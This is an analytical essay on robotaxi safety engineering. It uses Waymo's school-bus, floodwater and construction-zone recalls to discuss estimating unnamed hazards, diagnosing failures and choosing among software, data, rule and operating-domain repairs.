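The rate bound needs a named hazard. To estimate how often a fleet will meet something nobody has named, engineers can borrow a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. Suppose a fleet has logged $n$ unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and $n_1$ of those kinds have turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

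$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If 40 kinds of event each appear only once in a log of 10,000 events, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 0.4%. If the log were shuffled, the last event would be of a new kind only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 events. Engineers should therefore expect about four of the next 1,000 events to be of a new kind, and that share falls as they add kinds to the list.

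How quickly the 0.4% chance of seeing something new falls depends on how rare the unseen kinds of event are. Suppose the rarer events belong to 110 kinds, each accounting for one event in 10,000. About 40 kinds would appear in the log exactly once, and another 50,000 events would reveal almost all the rest. If there were instead 4,000 kinds, each accounting for one event in a million, about 40 would again appear once, but after another 50,000 events the chance of something new would still be about 0.38%. Engineers can tell the two cases apart by counting the kinds seen exactly twice, which would number about 20 in the first case and probably none in the second.

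The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past events, so it fails when a fleet moves from Phoenix to a city with snow. It also doesn't account for harm, so an oddly painted van and a child on a sledge count equally as new kinds of event.

Deciding what counts as a kind is a subtler difficulty. If engineers sort events by what the car did, every wrongly passed school bus belongs to one familiar kind, but sorting by cause separates a car that passed because its software judged that it was in the way from one that passed because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer. Software that lacks the concepts for these causes can't distinguish them, so automatic logging will tend to put new causes under old headings and make $n_1$ too small.

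### The school-bus recall as a test of repair

According to Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA, the first known event involving the August release occurred on 22 September 2025, about a week after most cars had received that release. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the fix reached the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

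The word "increased" implies that some cars had been passing buses before the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) also suggests this, with six incidents reported by the city's schools since May, though it doesn't date each one. If any happened before 20 August, the release can't have caused it, and reversing the release's effect wouldn't have prevented it.

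Austin's school district was the first to question the repair. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the district counted 19 violations that school year and that, according to its lawyer, five came after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

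The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children in clear daylight, and the car was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

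On these preliminary facts, the failure differs from the one in the recall. The car's system had the concept it needed, since its question named both the bus and the signals. It was uncertain, kept the car where it was and requested help, as designers of monitors and fallbacks intend. A human then wrongly answered that the bus wasn't signalling, which removed the protection. Given that answer, a rule that stops the car from making way for a bus would not have helped.

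The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the employee answered "No". An obvious step is to establish what the employee could see. With the strobe and camera in the earlier example, a single random frame has only a 5% chance of showing a lit lamp, while a few seconds of good video would usually show whether the lamps were flashing. The extended stop arms should have been visible in either, unless something hid them. Waymo should improve the employee's view if it was poor, and otherwise look at training, workload or the wording of the question. The company could also have the car treat a "No" as one more piece of evidence and compare it with what the car itself detects of the stop arms.

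Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis. But one stop isn't enough to estimate a rate for either group, and a software update can change how Waymo's whole fleet drives on the same day, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

NHTSA has opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives its number as RQ26006 and its opening date as 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and that NHTSA will look for their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

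Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 20 in the year after it, two thirds would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. Waymo's figure can still be used to bound the new rate. The period from the end of March to early November included roughly five months of school. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in 51 days, Waymo would have received about 35 in that time. It received none, so the upper bound on the new rate is less than a tenth of the old rate.

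That calculation assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that someone would have recorded each violation. Austin's school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Cities without such cameras would issue fewer citations for the same driving. The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars have improved since the winter, but it doesn't show that the November 2025 update caused the improvement. The January event shows that the update left at least one cause of the violations in place.

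### The flood recall as a test of diagnosis

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into Salado Creek. No one was hurt, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo wrote in its recall report, which NHTSA published, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The hazard was in the input, and the software had at least a rough concept of water too deep to cross.

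Three explanations remain. The car's input may have lacked the water's depth. The car may have had a depth estimate but misinterpreted it. Or it may have assessed the danger reasonably but followed a rule to slow down when it should have stopped. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping "on higher speed roadways", which best fits the third explanation, because a designer could have preferred slowing on fast roads, where a stopped car may be hit from behind.

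The comparison of losses used for braking also shows how such a rule could go wrong. If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop on a side street, the car should stop there whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 0.1%. If the risk of a rear-end collision makes a needless stop on a 40 mph road 50 times as bad, the threshold there rises to 5%. A car that estimates the chance at 3% would then stop on the side street but only slow down on the faster road. With a better estimate of the depth, it might have put the chance at 90% and stopped on both.

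Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the recording with the true depth supplied. If the car stopped in the replay, the problem was poor depth information, but if it still drove on, the problem was a bad rule. Waymo doesn't appear to have published such a test, and it left the cause field in the filing blank.

A robotaxi may be able to estimate the depth of water on a road without a new sensor, because still water has a level surface and robotaxis carry detailed maps. If the water's edge lies where the map puts the road at 100.0 metres above sea level, and the road dips to 99.4 metres, the water is 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. The method fails if the water is flowing down a slope or has washed the road away, but a car could still use it to reject many crossings.

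Waymo first restricted the cars' operation without changing how they judged water. On the day of the accident, it narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive, and used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

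The limits failed nine days later. Rhein-Zeitung's *Waymo-Robotaxis haben Problem mit überfluteten Straßen* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta on 20 May, before any weather warning had gone out. Waymo relies partly on such warnings, so it was missing an input. A control centre that relied on warnings alone would be unable to tell a street flooded by a sudden storm from a dry one. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

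Flooding was still stopping the cars in the autumn. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several caused traffic jams on 18 November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that five days later Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, citing severe forecasts and exceptionally high tides. Pausing on a forecast avoids the gap that Atlanta exposed, but leaves cars idle on days when the streets stay dry. As of late November 2026, no final remedy for the flood recall appears to be public.

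### Choosing among repairs

Developers have four main ways to repair a gap once they have found it:

| Repair | What it can fix | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add or move a sensor | The hazard left no usable trace | The software ignores or misreads the new data |
| Add data or a label | The trace was there, but the software misread it | The input has no trace, or the action rule is wrong |
| Change a rule | The reading was good enough, but the action was wrong | Perception never triggers the rule |
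| Narrow the operational design domain | Any of these, even before a diagnosis | Nobody notices in time that the car is outside it |

Waymo has used the last three for its recalls. It changed a rule for school buses, and has since told The Independent that it worked with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns, which suggests the rule wasn't the only problem. None of these recalls added a sensor. A company can send new software to thousands of cars within days, but adding a sensor means refitting each car, so companies have an incentive to look for a diagnosis that software can fix. That incentive is a reason to check the diagnosis, though it doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

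Another recall shows how hard these failures can be to fix, even when a company combines several repairs. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two causes, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognize the zones, or it prioritized avoiding other hazards. The first calls for better recognition and the second for a better rule. Waymo provided both, and added lower speeds wherever a car detects a possible construction zone, better advance information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. It began returning to motorways on 25 June.

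The problem came back in November, when three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, but it was still developing the remedy. Because Waymo had never published which of the two causes was behind each event, outsiders can't tell whether the June repair failed or a third cause had been present all along.

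A second recall filed the same day concerns a case where memory would have helped. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer, and the car was then in a collision. More images of police officers would not teach a car that an officer hidden from view is still directing traffic, but a rule that keeps the last instruction in force for a while might help. Waymo finished the recall update on 6 November.

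Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest repair and often the right first step, since it protects people before engineers agree on the cause. But it also stops the fleet from producing the evidence that would show whether a later repair works. A fleet that stays off freeways has no freeway construction-zone incidents, regardless of how its software would behave there. California will lift its ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, and the company plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive error-free encounters with closures, all using the software it intends to release.
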